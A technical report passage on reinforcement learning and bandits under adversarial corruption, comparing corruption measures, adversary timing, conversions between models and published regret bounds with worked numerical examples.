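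They propose measuring corruption by Λ, the number of steps at which transitions may be adversarial. These steps are the same in every episode. The adversary may choose any transition probabilities at these steps, while the probabilities at all other steps are unknown but fixed. For the router, Λ is 1 regardless of how large the changes are or how long the run is.

Λ is large for some attacks that are negligible when measured by a budget. If an adversary corrupts every transition in a single ten-step episode and then stops, Λ is 9, because the tenth step has no later state to corrupt. Lykouris and colleagues would count one corrupted episode. Schlisselberg and colleagues' main algorithms must also be given the vulnerable steps, whereas a budget does not depend on where the corruption falls.

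### When in an episode the adversary acts

The learner draws an action only once in a bandit round, but in an episode the adversary may gain information at several points: when the learner chooses a randomised policy, when it draws a specific policy from it, and at every step, when a state and an action occur.

| When the adversary fixes the corruption | Papers |
|---|---|
| Before the first episode, knowing the algorithm | Jin and colleagues |
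| Before each episode, from the history of earlier ones | Wei and colleagues |
| After the learner's randomised policy, before its draw | Lykouris and colleagues |
| At each step, after the state and action | Ye and colleagues (2022), Ye and colleagues (2024) |
| At each step, after the genuine reward and next state as well | Zhang and colleagues |

In this report's terms, the first adversary is oblivious, the next two are weak and the last two are strong. The second and third differ little, since an adversary that knows the algorithm and the whole history can usually compute the randomised policy. The "non-cheated" adversary acts at the same point as that of Lykouris and colleagues. The "cheated" one may act after the learner has drawn a definite policy, or even at each step.

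Those two cases differ in an MDP. An adversary that knows the drawn policy knows which action the learner would take in every state, but not which states the episode will reach. Suppose the site always shows the article and then chooses between two offers with equal probability, and bored readers make up a tenth of the visits. The adversary wants to raise the mean reward of one offer by 0.5 on 100 occasions when a bored reader receives it.

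An adversary that acts at each step waits for these occasions and uses 50 units of reward corruption. An adversary that knows only the drawn policy must corrupt about 1,000 of the episodes in which the site will make that offer, because nine out of ten readers will turn out to be engaged. This takes 500 units under a measure such as C_r, which counts the largest change whether or not the learner sees it. An adversary that must act before the policy is drawn needs to corrupt about 2,000 episodes, which takes 1,000 units.

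If a bandit learner is deterministic, a weak adversary has all the information that a strong one has. In an MDP, an adversary that commits before the episode still can't predict the whole path, even if the learner's policy is deterministic, because the environment is random. This gives only limited protection, because measures based on the largest change don't increase when the adversary corrupts more states at the same step by the same amount. With the same 1,000 units, the adversary could also raise the reward of that offer for engaged readers.

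As in bandits, the measure of corruption mostly depends on when the adversary acts. Papers in which the adversary commits before the episode use the largest change over all states and actions, while the two papers by Ye and colleagues count changes only at the states and actions the learner visited.

### Converting rewards, horizons and C

The published figures also depend on the maximum total reward per episode. Lykouris and colleagues and Jin and colleagues allow a reward or loss of up to 1 per step, so an episode's total can reach H. Wei and colleagues divide all rewards by H, and both papers by Ye and colleagues limit an episode's total reward to 1. Converting from a maximum total of 1 to a maximum of H multiplies rewards, changes to rewards, and regret by H, but leaves transition probabilities, and therefore δ, unchanged.

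In one example, episodes have ten steps and each state can occur at only one step. In 1,000 episodes, the adversary changes one action's transition probabilities at the first step from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, and the learner takes that action every time.

| Measure | Most an episode can pay | Total corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted episodes | 10 | 1,000 |
| C_p | 10 | 200 |
| Largest change in the Bellman update, times H | 1 | 1,000 |
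| Change in the Bellman update at visited pairs | 1 | 100 |
| Probability ratio | 1 | 1,000 |

Three of the totals are 1,000, but they are not equivalent. A bound that allows regret equal to Wei and colleagues' C allows regret of 1,000 on a scale where an episode's total reward is at most 1, which is equivalent to 10,000 on the scale used by Lykouris and colleagues.

C_p looks small because it omits the factor H. On the scale of 10, the nine remaining steps are worth between 0 and 9, so a shift of 0.1 in probability can change a policy's value by 0.9. Over 1,000 episodes, this change can add up to 900, more than four times C_p. A regret bound in terms of C_p therefore needs another factor that grows with H. Jin and colleagues include one in their full theorem but omit it from the summary rate √T + C_p.

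Wei and colleagues' measure, by contrast, overstates the attack's effect. On their scale, the attack can change values by at most 90 in total, while C is 1,000. Most of the difference comes from the factor H, which allows for an attack at all ten steps, although the adversary attacked at only one.

In the 2022 paper by Ye and colleagues, the total of 100 applies only to the first step, and an adversary with the same ζ could add as much corruption at each of the other nine. The corruption term in their regret bound is ζ times a measure of the complexity of the functions the learner has to fit. That measure is a sum over the H steps, so the bound contains a factor of H that does not appear in the formula. The factor is explicit in the 2024 paper. In discounted problems, such as the one Zhang and colleagues study, 1/(1 − γ) plays a similar role to H.

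The measures can also fall in the reverse order. If the adversary replaces everything in a single ten-step episode, the count of corrupted episodes is 1, while C_p can reach 18 for the nine transitions between steps and the measure of Wei and colleagues can reach 11. The episode count is therefore low for a few severe attacks and high for many slight ones.

Even T needs converting between papers, because Lykouris and colleagues use it for the total number of steps, while most of the other papers use it for the number of episodes. With a million episodes of ten steps each, √T is about 3,162 under the first definition and 1,000 under the second.

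Descriptions of a single paper can also differ in how they measure corruption. In the slides for their conference talk, *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021) define C as the number of corrupted time steps. The abstract of the published paper, *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (2021), refers to the number of corrupted episodes. Zhang's lecture slides define C as the number of corrupted steps in each episode. With 1,000 episodes of ten steps, C = 5 would permit 5 corrupted steps in the whole run under the first definition, up to 50 under the second and up to 5,000 under the third.

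The application in the talk supports the first definition. In a block MDP, the learner sees a rich observation, such as an image, and must infer which of a few hidden states produced it. Wu and colleagues treat each mistake as a corrupted state. If the learner misreads a state with probability ε, they set C to ε times the total number of steps across all episodes, up to a logarithmic factor. For ε = 0.001 and 10,000 episodes of ten steps, that is about 100 corrupted steps.

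## What can be guaranteed when transitions are corrupted

An adversary that controls only the losses of a Markov decision process (MDP) cannot prevent learning, even if it changes every loss in every episode. Take an MDP with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, in which the adversary fixes all the losses in advance and the transitions never change. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, achieve regret of order

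H√(SAT)

against the best fixed policy, up to logarithms, and no algorithm can do better. The learner does not know the transitions and sees only the losses on its own path. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, the rate is 100,000, out of a possible loss of 10 million. The bound also contains a second term that hardly grows with T but is about two billion in this example, even without constants. The full guarantee therefore becomes informative only after some 200 million episodes.

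Li and Tsuchiya's algorithm relies on fixed transitions. To estimate the loss at a state and action without bias, a learner has to divide the observed loss by the probability of reaching that state and action, which depends on the unknown transitions. The algorithm stores each observed loss and feeds it into the policy updates gradually, while it learns from later episodes how often the earlier policy would have reached the same state. If the transitions changed between episodes, the later episodes would not provide reliable information about the earlier one.

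### Arbitrary transitions in every episode

If the adversary also chooses the transitions, the first obstacle is computation. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) studies an oblivious adversary and a learner that sees all the losses and transitions after each round. The learner can treat every policy as an expert and use a version of Hedge. If the effect of the starting state fades quickly, the regret is of order √(T log N) for N policies. With 20 states and 5 actions at each of 10 steps, N is 5^200, or about 10^140. The regret bound depends only on log N, which is about 322, but the algorithm has to store a weight for every policy.

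Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm with sublinear regret would also solve learning parity with noise. In that problem, each example is a random string of n bits, labelled by whether the number of ones in a hidden set of positions is odd or even, but a fixed share of the labels, say 10 per cent, are wrong. The best known algorithm takes time 2^{O(n/log n)}, and some cryptographic systems depend on the problem being hard.

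A small MDP illustrates the connection. Each step has two states, "even" and "odd", and the learner starts in "even". At step i it can skip position i, which leaves the state unchanged, or include it, which switches the state if the i-th bit of this episode's string is 1. The final loss is 0 if the last state matches the label and 1 otherwise. The policy that includes exactly the hidden positions incurs a loss of 1 in only 10 per cent of episodes. A learner whose average loss approaches 10 per cent must therefore predict the labels of new strings almost as well as the hidden rule does.

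The adversary in this example needs control over both the transitions, which encode the string, and the losses, which encode the label. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears in a shortest-path version of the problem when the adversary chooses the graph but the edge losses come from fixed distributions. Each path's expected loss is then linear in unknown weights, so efficient linear bandit methods apply. If the adversary uses only a few different graphs, there is also an efficient algorithm whose regret is proportional to the number of graphs.

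A learner that sees only its own path faces a second obstacle, which unlimited computing power does not remove. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved that its regret can be at least of order

min(√(2^H·T), T),

even with two states and two actions per step. Their construction works like a combination lock. Schlisselberg and colleagues give a simpler version, with a secret code of H actions that stays the same throughout the run. At each step one state is good and the other bad, and a new coin toss decides which is which in every episode. The right action in the good state leads to the next good state. A wrong action leads to the bad state, and the learner then stays on the bad side until the end. Only a learner that finishes on the good side has a slightly better chance of a low final loss.

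Because the states swap roles at random, the sequence of states looks like coin tosses whatever the learner does. The learner can't tell whether it has entered none of the code correctly or everything except the last action. Only the final loss gives any information, and it depends on whether the whole code was right, so the problem is a bandit with one arm for each possible code. With two actions, there are about a thousand codes for H = 10, a million for H = 20 and a billion for H = 30. The adversary never reacts to the learner, and the best policy plays the code.

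In the setting of this result, regret grows linearly until the number of episodes is comparable to the number of codes, after which sublinear regret is possible. Later papers often describe the result less precisely, as showing that sublinear regret is impossible. The result also depends on the learner not seeing all the transitions after an episode, because it could then read off the code immediately.

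Schlisselberg and colleagues derive rates for different kinds of feedback, comparing the learner with the best policy that chooses actions from the current step and state. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use a stronger benchmark that also includes policies with memory of the whole episode. Memory does not improve the best policy in a fixed MDP, but it can help when transitions vary, because the early states of an episode may reveal which transitions are in force. The table gives the rates for a million episodes with two states and two actions per step, omitting constants and logarithms.

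| What the learner sees | Benchmark | Rate | H = 10 | H = 20 | H = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses and transitions | no memory | √(H³ST) | 44,700 | 126,500 | 232,400 |
| Losses on its path, all transitions | no memory | √(H³S²AT) | 89,400 | 253,000 | 464,800 |
| Only its own path | no memory | √(A^H·ST) | 45,300 | 1,448,000 | above HT |
| Only its own path | with memory | √((SA)^H·T) | 1,024,000 | above HT | above HT |

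Matching lower bounds exist for every row except the second, where the lower bound is smaller by a factor of √S. The number of steps appears in the exponent only when the learner has to infer the transitions from its own path.

The exponent shrinks if the adversary controls only a few steps. For Λ known vulnerable steps, Schlisselberg and colleagues obtain regret against policies with memory of order

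H·S^Λ·√(S·A^{Λ+1}·T),

apart from terms without Λ in the exponent. Their algorithm estimates how likely a policy is to reach each state, given what happened at the vulnerable steps. These conditional probabilities stay the same from episode to episode, because they depend only on the fixed transitions. If the learner doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, it can run one copy of the algorithm for every possible set of Λ steps, which adds regret of order T^{2/3}.

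### Why defences for bandits do not carry over

Most work on corrupted transitions instead assumes that most episodes are uncorrupted, as in a corrupted bandit. Bandit defences still fail under this assumption, but for different reasons.

Elimination fails even on clean data. Suppose a combination lock has 20 steps and two actions, the good and bad states no longer swap roles, and only the full code earns a reward of 1. An elimination algorithm that samples its remaining actions uniformly cannot discard any action until it sees a reward, and it enters the correct code in only about one in 2^20 (about a million) episodes. It incurs a regret of 1 in nearly all the others. Lykouris and colleagues proved this exponential regret for naive elimination.

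UCBVI opens the same lock in a number of episodes that grows polynomially with H. The Bellman update passes UCBVI's bonuses for rarely tried actions back to earlier steps, so the learner returns to the furthest good state it has found and tries the untested action there. But like UCB1, UCBVI fails when corruption comes early.

Running fast and slow layers side by side, as in the 2018 bandit algorithm, creates a different problem in an MDP. In a bandit, a slow layer can correct the fast ones because they all choose from the same arms. In an MDP, corruption may send a fast layer into states that the slow layer's own policy never visits. The slow layer then has no data from those states and cannot correct the fast layer's choices there. Lykouris and colleagues call this a trajectory mismatch.

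BARBAR keeps sampling every arm instead of eliminating any. But if each policy counts as an arm, there are far too many to sample separately.

### Supervised layers

Lykouris and colleagues solve the mismatch by letting slower layers take over mid-episode. Their algorithm, SUPERVISED.C, has about log₂T layers, and layer ℓ should withstand about 2^ℓ corrupted episodes.

1. Before each episode, every layer runs UCBVI, starting with the slowest. It computes both an upper and a lower bound on the value of each action, because upper bounds alone can never show that an action is bad.
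2. If an action's upper bound is below another action's lower bound, the layer withholds it from the next faster layer for that episode. The faster layer chooses among the remaining actions.
3. The episode starts in layer 1. Before each step, the learner may switch from its current layer ℓ to a slower layer n, with probability 2^{−(n−ℓ)}/(2nH). It never switches back to a faster one.
4. At the end, the learner adds the episode to the records of the last layer it used.

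Each layer computes its bounds in two ways and uses the tighter result. The first uses only the layer's own episodes, with a small allowance for corruption. The second uses all episodes, with an allowance of order 2^ℓ divided by the number of visits.

An episode enters the records of layer ℓ with probability below 2^{−ℓ}, so layer 9 is reliable with 500 corrupted episodes, as in the bandit version. If H = 10, the chance of switching directly from layer 1 to layer 9 before a given step is 1 in 46,080, so this happens about 22 times at each step in a million episodes. After each switch, layer 9 can play the rest of the episode from a state that layer 1 has reached, which provides data for supervising layer 1 there.

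Because the reliable layer learns so slowly, the amount of corruption again multiplies the clean regret. With C corrupted episodes, the regret is of order

(1 + C)·min(√T, G) + C²,

leaving out logarithms and the dependence on S, A and H. G is a sum of terms like H/Δ over states and actions, where Δ is the gap of a single action. On clean data this nearly matches the best algorithms. The powers of H make the guarantee weak in practice, since the C² term also contains a factor H⁶SA. This is 100 million for 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, although Lykouris and colleagues did not try to reduce the dependence on H.

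### From multiplying to adding

A learner that knows a limit on the corruption can do much better by widening UCBVI's bonuses, just as a bandit learner widens its confidence intervals. After N visits to a state and action, the extra width is again of order C/N. The sum of 1/N over all visits to one pair is about log T, so the wider bonuses add order SA·C to the regret, apart from logarithms and powers of H. Wu, Yang and colleagues proved in 2021 that a learner that knows such a limit can achieve √T + C regret, and that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on C.

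*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* obtained the first additive bounds for a learner that does not know the budget. Its first algorithm adapts BARBAR, with policies in place of arms. It avoids sampling each policy separately by using the same exploratory episodes to estimate the values of many policies at once. Against a weak adversary, with budgets C_r for rewards and C_p for transitions, the regret is of order

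min(√T, 1/Δ) + (1 + C_p)(C_p + C_r),

if we write 1/Δ for the paper's measure of how hard the policies are to tell apart. If the adversary corrupts only rewards, C_p is 0 and the last term is just C_r. The quadratic term comes from corrupted transitions, which can prevent the exploration from finishing on schedule, so that the algorithm has to repeat it.

A second algorithm has regret of order √T + (C_p + C_r)² against an adversary that acts after seeing the learner's policy or actions. A one-step MDP is a bandit, so the earlier impossibility result for strong adversaries also applies here. It implies that no agnostic learner with clean regret of order √T can improve on the exponent 2. Neither algorithm is computationally efficient.

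Against a weak adversary, Wei and colleagues removed the square on C. Their method, COBE, compares copies of UCBVI that assume different corruption budgets, and it efficiently achieves regret of order √T + C without knowing C. The table compares the rates for a million episodes, each with a total reward of at most 1, and treats C as the same quantity in every row. It includes √((1 + C)T), the rate of several other methods.

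| Rate | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + C)√T + C² | 11,100 | 111,000 | above T | above T |
| √T + C² | 1,100 | 11,000 | above T | above T |
| √((1 + C)T) | 3,300 | 10,000 | 31,600 | 100,000 |
| √T + C | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

G-COBE improves √T to min(1/Δ, √T), but the gap Δ between the two best policies can be tiny even if every wrong action is clearly worse than the best one. Suppose a wrong action lowers the expected return by 0.1, but only in a state that the learner reaches once in a thousand episodes. Two policies that differ only in that state have values 0.0001 apart, so 1/Δ is 10,000. If T is 1,000,000, then √T is only 1,000, and the refined bound is no improvement. The quantity G in Lykouris and colleagues' bound depends on the 0.1 rather than the 0.0001. Wei and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can achieve min(G, √T)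 + C.

UCBVI estimates the transition probabilities, while Q-learning, another standard algorithm, updates its estimates of action values directly. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) gives a version of Q-learning with the same guarantee as the ordinary one, apart from an additive term proportional to the fraction of rewards that are corrupted, and proves that such a term is unavoidable. The paper leaves corrupted transitions to future work.

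### Arbitrary losses together with corrupted transitions

The results so far measure regret in the normal process, so corrupted losses and corrupted transitions both add to it. Jin and colleagues measure regret in the corrupted episodes, against the best fixed policy, and obtain a rate of √T + C_p. This rate holds even if the losses are arbitrary in every episode. Suppose that over a million episodes the adversary changes the losses by 100,000 in total and the transitions by 100. Ignoring constants, their rate gives 1,100, while a bound that also includes the changes to the losses gives about 101,100. As in a bandit, converting their bound into one on regret in the normal process can bring back the term for corrupted losses.

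The term C_p comes from estimating a single set of transition probabilities when the real ones vary. Wang and colleagues explain that the average of a policy's visit probabilities over the episodes differs from its visit probabilities under the average transitions. Suppose a policy succeeds only if two transitions in a row go well. Both are certain to go well in half of the episodes and certain to fail in the other half, so the policy succeeds half the time. Under the average transitions, each goes well with probability ½, so the policy would succeed only a quarter of the time. This error of ¼ per episode doesn't shrink with more data. If the transitions change little in total, the errors add up to an amount proportional to C_p.

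Wang and colleagues avoid the error by estimating the probabilities of whole trajectories, so their regret is exponential in H but does not contain C_p. Jin and colleagues' bound is much smaller when corruption is moderate. With two states and two actions per step, H = 20 and a million episodes, the rate for arbitrary transitions against policies without memory was about 1.4 million. Even if C_p is multiplied by H, √T + C_p stays below this until C_p reaches about 70,000, an average change of 0.07 per episode.

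When the transitions are fixed and only the losses are corrupted, observed regret again grows with the square root of the corruption. For feedback on all the losses, *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* proves a regret bound of order U + √(UC), plus terms that grow only with log²T. Here U is H²S²A·log²T/Δ_min, and Δ_min is the smallest gap.

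### Linear and general function classes

When there are too many states to visit, the learner has to generalise from those it has visited. In a linear MDP, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. The standard algorithm, LSVI-UCB, estimates the Bellman update by least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty.

Wei and colleagues show that the usual way of making such algorithms robust, by enlarging the bonus, leads to regret of order √(CT) in the worst case, so a better analysis alone cannot give √T + C. With c_t for the corruption in episode t, their efficient method has regret of order √T plus the root-mean-square measure

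√(T·Σ c_t²).

This measure, also used for linear bandits, is at most of order √(CT), which gives a rate of √((1 + C)T) for the computationally efficient method. Wei and colleagues also achieve √T + C for linear MDPs, but only with a computationally inefficient method. For the broader class of MDPs with low Bellman-eluder dimension, they obtain √((1 + C)T), also inefficiently, and leave open whether √T + C is possible.

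For linear contextual bandits, CW-OFUL closed this gap in efficiency by giving uncertain observations less weight. The 2022 paper by Ye and colleagues extends the weights to nonlinear functions. It measures uncertainty by how much functions that fit the earlier data almost equally well can still disagree about the new state and action. If U is this uncertainty, the learner divides the observation's weight by

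σ = max(1, U/α)

for a small number α. This is the same rule as CW-OFUL's, and it likewise requires a limit on C, because α has to be proportional to 1/C.

Ye and colleagues applied the same idea in 2024 to learners that estimate transition probabilities by maximum likelihood. This required a new argument, because the effect of a corrupted observation on a likelihood depends on the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, while in least squares it is the product of the size of the corruption and the uncertainty. The paper therefore uses the probability-ratio measure. It also assumes that every candidate model's probabilities are within a factor B of the true ones, and it measures uncertainty by the total variation between the candidate models' predictions.

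For a class of M models and a strong adversary, the regret is of order

H·log B·√(T·E·log M) + C·H·E,

where E is the eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of states and actions in which each one can still reveal a difference between models that nearly agree on all the earlier ones. For linear MDPs, Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound of order HdC, which matches the corruption term.

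The weights are easy to describe, but in each episode the algorithm also has to find the most optimistic model among all those that fit the data, which is usually intractable for a large model class. Uncertainty weighting therefore gives the additive rate for much more general MDPs, but not with a computationally efficient algorithm. For linear MDPs, the efficient method of Wei and colleagues still has the rate √((1 + C)T).

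## Carrying a guarantee from one model to another

A guarantee for one model of corruption often holds in another, but usually in only one direction. Bogunovic and colleagues note that an upper bound on regret is stronger when it covers a more powerful adversary. A strong adversary can carry out any attack available to a weak or an oblivious one, so an upper bound that holds against a strong adversary also holds against the other two. Lower bounds carry over in the opposite direction, because a strong adversary can force any loss that an oblivious one can.

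The measures of corruption follow the same pattern. Because C ≤ C∞ ≤ the number of corrupted rounds, a regret bound of 10C still holds if either larger quantity replaces C. An adversary that can force a loss with C∞ = 1,000 can also force it when C is limited to 1,000, because the same attack satisfies both limits. An agnostic algorithm keeps its guarantee when the budget is known, and a loss that is unavoidable with a known budget is also unavoidable with an unknown one.

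A bound carried over from another model is valid but may be loose. For linear bandits with a fixed set of actions, a corruption term of dC implies one of dC∞, where d is the number of features. Liu and colleagues showed that √d·C∞ is possible, which is a fifth as large when d is 25.

Removing the gap from a bound can also weaken it. Bogunovic and colleagues consider an earlier bound for linear bandits of order C/Δ + 1/Δ². If every suboptimal action has gap Δ, regret is also at most ΔT, and the best gap-free bound that follows from these two is of order √(CT) + T^{2/3}. For a million rounds and C = 1,000, that is about 41,600. With the dimension held fixed, their direct bound of √T + C is 2,000, even though it covers a stronger adversary.

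### Reading C∞ as C

Many papers write C for both measures, but one cannot be substituted for the other. For two ads over 100,000 rounds, Exp3's guarantee on true rewards is of order √(KT) + C∞, where √(KT) is about 447. In the attack described earlier, a strong adversary erased about 395 clicks. Using 395 as C∞ would suggest a loss of about 842, but the learner lost about 19,870.

The attack's C∞ was about 60,000, so the loss was within the correct bound. No constant factor could make the substitution valid, because the number of erased clicks grows only with √T, while the loss grows with T.

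### Clipping unbounded outliers

If at most a fraction ε of the T rounds are corrupted and no change exceeds B, the total corruption is at most BεT. Bogunovic and colleagues use this bound to apply their budget-based algorithm to contaminated data. The reverse conversion fails because an adversary with a budget can concentrate its changes in a short period. The conversion also requires a finite B, so it does not apply to the setting of *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, which allows false rewards of any size.

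Clipping can supply the limit. Wei and colleagues consider mean rewards between 0 and 1, sub-Gaussian noise, and corruption of any size. With high probability, all the honest rewards lie in a range that the learner can compute in advance. The learner replaces any reward outside this range with the nearest endpoint. When the honest rewards all lie in the range, clipping leaves them unchanged. It also never increases the gap between a false reward and the honest one it replaced, and it limits that gap to the width of the range.

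Over a million rounds with normal noise of standard deviation 1, all honest rewards lie between −5.75 and 6.75 with probability 99 per cent. Clipping rewards to this range limits the total corruption from a thousand outliers of any size to 12,500 units. Di and Gu assume that honest observations lie between −2 and 2, so clipping to that range limits each round's corruption to 4 and changes their regret bound only by constants.

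In the earlier mite example, nineteen counts averaged 100 and the twentieth was a mistaken 10,000. If the beekeeper knows that genuine counts lie between 60 and 140, clipping changes the 10,000 to 140 and lowers the average from 595 to 102. The method can fail without a known range. A finite variance does not provide a range, since genuine rewards may occasionally be very large, and clipping those would bias the average. A very wide range gives little protection, as in the earlier salary example.

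### A model that is wrong in every round

Suppose the learner assumes that rewards are linear, but the mean reward f(a) of each action differs from ⟨a, θ⟩ by up to ε. The learner sees the same data as in a linear problem where an adversary adds f(a) − ⟨a, θ⟩ to the reward in every round. Over T rounds, the total corruption is at most εT, and regret measured on f differs from regret measured on the linear function by at most 2εT.

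*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* therefore sets CW-OFUL's budget to εT and obtains regret of order d√T + dεT. With 25 features, a million rounds and ε = 0.001, the second term is 25,000. For algorithms designed for misspecification, the corresponding term is √d·εT, which is 5,000 here.

CW-OFUL's bound is larger because it also holds against a strong adversary. A fixed model error does not depend on the learner's draw, so C∞ is at most εT. For a fixed set of actions, randomised elimination's √d·C∞ bound therefore also gives 5,000. If the actions change from round to round, a bound in the root-mean-square measure gives the same result, because √(T·Tε²) = εT. Wei and colleagues introduced this measure partly to recover such bounds.

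The conversion does not work well in reverse. Bounds for misspecification depend on the largest error in any round, so a single reward that is wrong by 1 sets ε = 1 and makes the bound larger than T.

### Errors proportional to the gap

Liu and colleagues also study models that are accurate for good actions but may be inaccurate for bad ones. This can happen when people put most of their modelling effort into near-optimal behaviour. The error for action a is at most ρ·Δ(a), where the gap Δ(a) is how far a's value is below that of the best action. With ρ = 0.04, the error can be up to 0.02 for an action with a gap of 0.5, but only up to 0.0004 for one with a gap of 0.01.

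Any algorithm with regret of at most A√T + B·C under a known budget can handle such errors, provided that ρ is at most ½ and at most 1/(4B). The learner encounters total corruption of at most

Σ_t ρ·Δ(a_t),

which is ρ times its own regret. It has to set a budget before it knows that regret, but it can use A√T/B. While the corruption stays within this budget, regret is at most 2A√T in the linear model, and at most twice that on the real rewards. The corruption is therefore at most 4ρA√T, which is no more than the budget. Apart from random fluctuations, the learner never exceeds its budget, and its regret stays of order A√T. The argument requires the algorithm's guarantee to hold after every round, not only at the end.

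It also requires a bound in C rather than C∞, because C∞ would include errors on bad actions that the learner no longer takes. With ρ = 0.04 and a largest gap of 0.5, C∞ can be 20,000 over a million rounds, however well the learner plays.

For linear bandits, B is of order d, so this reduction works for ρ up to about 1/d. Liu and colleagues give a specialised algorithm that works up to about 1/√d, and prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret for larger ρ. With 25 features, the two limits are 0.04 and 0.2, ignoring constants and logarithms. The reduction also gives the first such guarantee for reinforcement learning. It covers linear MDPs in which the expected model error under each policy is at most ρ times the gap between the best value and that policy's value, for ρ up to about 1/(dH).

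### Corrupted episodes as changes of environment

In a switching model, the environment may change L times and stays fixed between changes. Lykouris and colleagues point out in their paper on episodic reinforcement learning that a corrupted episode amounts to two changes, one into the corrupted process and one back. C corrupted episodes therefore amount to at most 2C changes.

They report that the best algorithm for switching environments has regret of order √(LT). If 1,000 corrupted episodes are scattered over a million, this regret is about 44,700, ignoring the dependence on states, actions and steps. COBE's rate of √T + C is 2,000 if C is taken to be the number of corrupted episodes. An earlier switching algorithm has regret of order T^{2/3}, or 10,000, even if the environment never changes. Neither switching algorithm gives the lower regret that is possible when the gaps are large.

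The switching model is more useful if all the corrupted episodes are consecutive and share the same altered process. They then count as only two changes, and the rate, measured against the best policy for each episode, falls to about 1,400. The reverse conversion is rarely useful, as a permanent change shows. If a news site's readers change their habits once, halfway through a million visits, that is one change in the switching model but 500,000 corrupted episodes in a corruption model that treats the original habits as normal.

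### When adversarial rewards can absorb corruption

With K separate arms and a weak adversary, algorithms for adversarial rewards such as Exp3.P handle corruption without modification. The adversary chooses a corrupted reward for every arm before the learner draws one, so the learner faces an ordinary adversarial bandit. Its regret on the corrupted rewards is of order √(KT), and converting to true rewards adds at most 2C∞.

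This reasoning fails for linear rewards, even if the adversary is weak. In an adversarial linear bandit, the weights may change every round, but the rewards must remain a linear function of the features. In the earlier example of ads A, B and a mixture of the two, an adversary can lower only the mixed ad's reward. No choice of weights produces those rewards, so the guarantee for adversarial linear bandits doesn't apply. With K separate arms, each arm has its own weight, so the adversary can change any reward independently.

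Di and Gu give two reasons why a strong adversary's corruption cannot be treated as part of the adversarial linear rewards. First, the corruption depends on the action drawn, so no weights chosen before the draw can account for the observations. Second, regret is defined by the clean rewards rather than the corrupted ones.

The difference in scoring is an obstacle even with K separate arms. The √(KT) guarantee holds for the rewards that a strong adversary plans before the draw, but converting it to a guarantee for true rewards can add C + C∞, and the adversary's budget limits only C.

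### One thousand falsified clicks

Suppose a learner has 10 arms and 1,000,000 rounds, and an adversary falsifies 1,000 clicks, changing the reward by 1 each time. The clean regret is of order √(KT), or about 3,160. The table gives the order of the additional regret on true rewards, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Model | What the learner knows | Order of added regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
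| Weak adversary, C∞ = 1,000 | the budget | C∞ | 1,000 |
| Weak adversary, C∞ = 1,000 | no budget | C∞ | 1,000 |
| Strong adversary, C = 1,000 | the budget | KC | 10,000 |
| Strong adversary, C = 1,000 | no budget | KC² | 10,000,000, so no useful guarantee |
| Each reward false with probability 0.001 | the probability | at most εT | 1,000 |
| At most 0.001 of each arm's rewards false at any time | the share | at most εT | 1,000 |

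The second row uses the best known rate. The original BARBAR bound of Gupta and colleagues would give 10,000.

In the fourth row, the bound is ten times the largest possible loss. The fixed guess of √T, here 1,000, would still protect the learner, but it would add regret of order 10,000 whether or not anyone attacks. Wang and colleagues point out that a weak adversary needs a budget of order T to force linear regret on the best agnostic algorithms, while a strong one needs only order √T.

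A fraction of 0.001 also gives about 1,000 false clicks, but the adversary can't use them all on one arm or at the start of the run. It can shift each arm's average by only about 0.001, so it can hide a gap of at most about 0.002 between two arms. Playing an arm within 0.002 of the best for the whole run loses at most about 2,000 clicks, which is of order εT.

With larger gaps, the added regret is far smaller. If all nine worse arms have a gap of 0.1, random contamination leaves an observed gap of at least 0.0989. The learner must then explore about 2 per cent more, which raises the clean term Σ 1/Δ(a) from 90 to about 92. If the adversary can instead contaminate up to 0.001 of all rounds in total, it can choose when to attack, and the first four rows apply.

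To use the table, a platform must know which quantity its count of false clicks represents. An audit of the click records measures C. Suppose it finds 1,000 false clicks on an ad that the learner showed in one round out of 100, and a bot had committed to each falsification before the draw. The bot must have corrupted about 100,000 page views, so C∞ is about 100,000, and the added regret in the first two rows is on the order of 100,000 rather than 1,000. If an algorithm had shown the ad ten times as often against the same bot, it would have recorded about 10,000 false clicks. A value of C measured under one algorithm is therefore not a safe budget for another.
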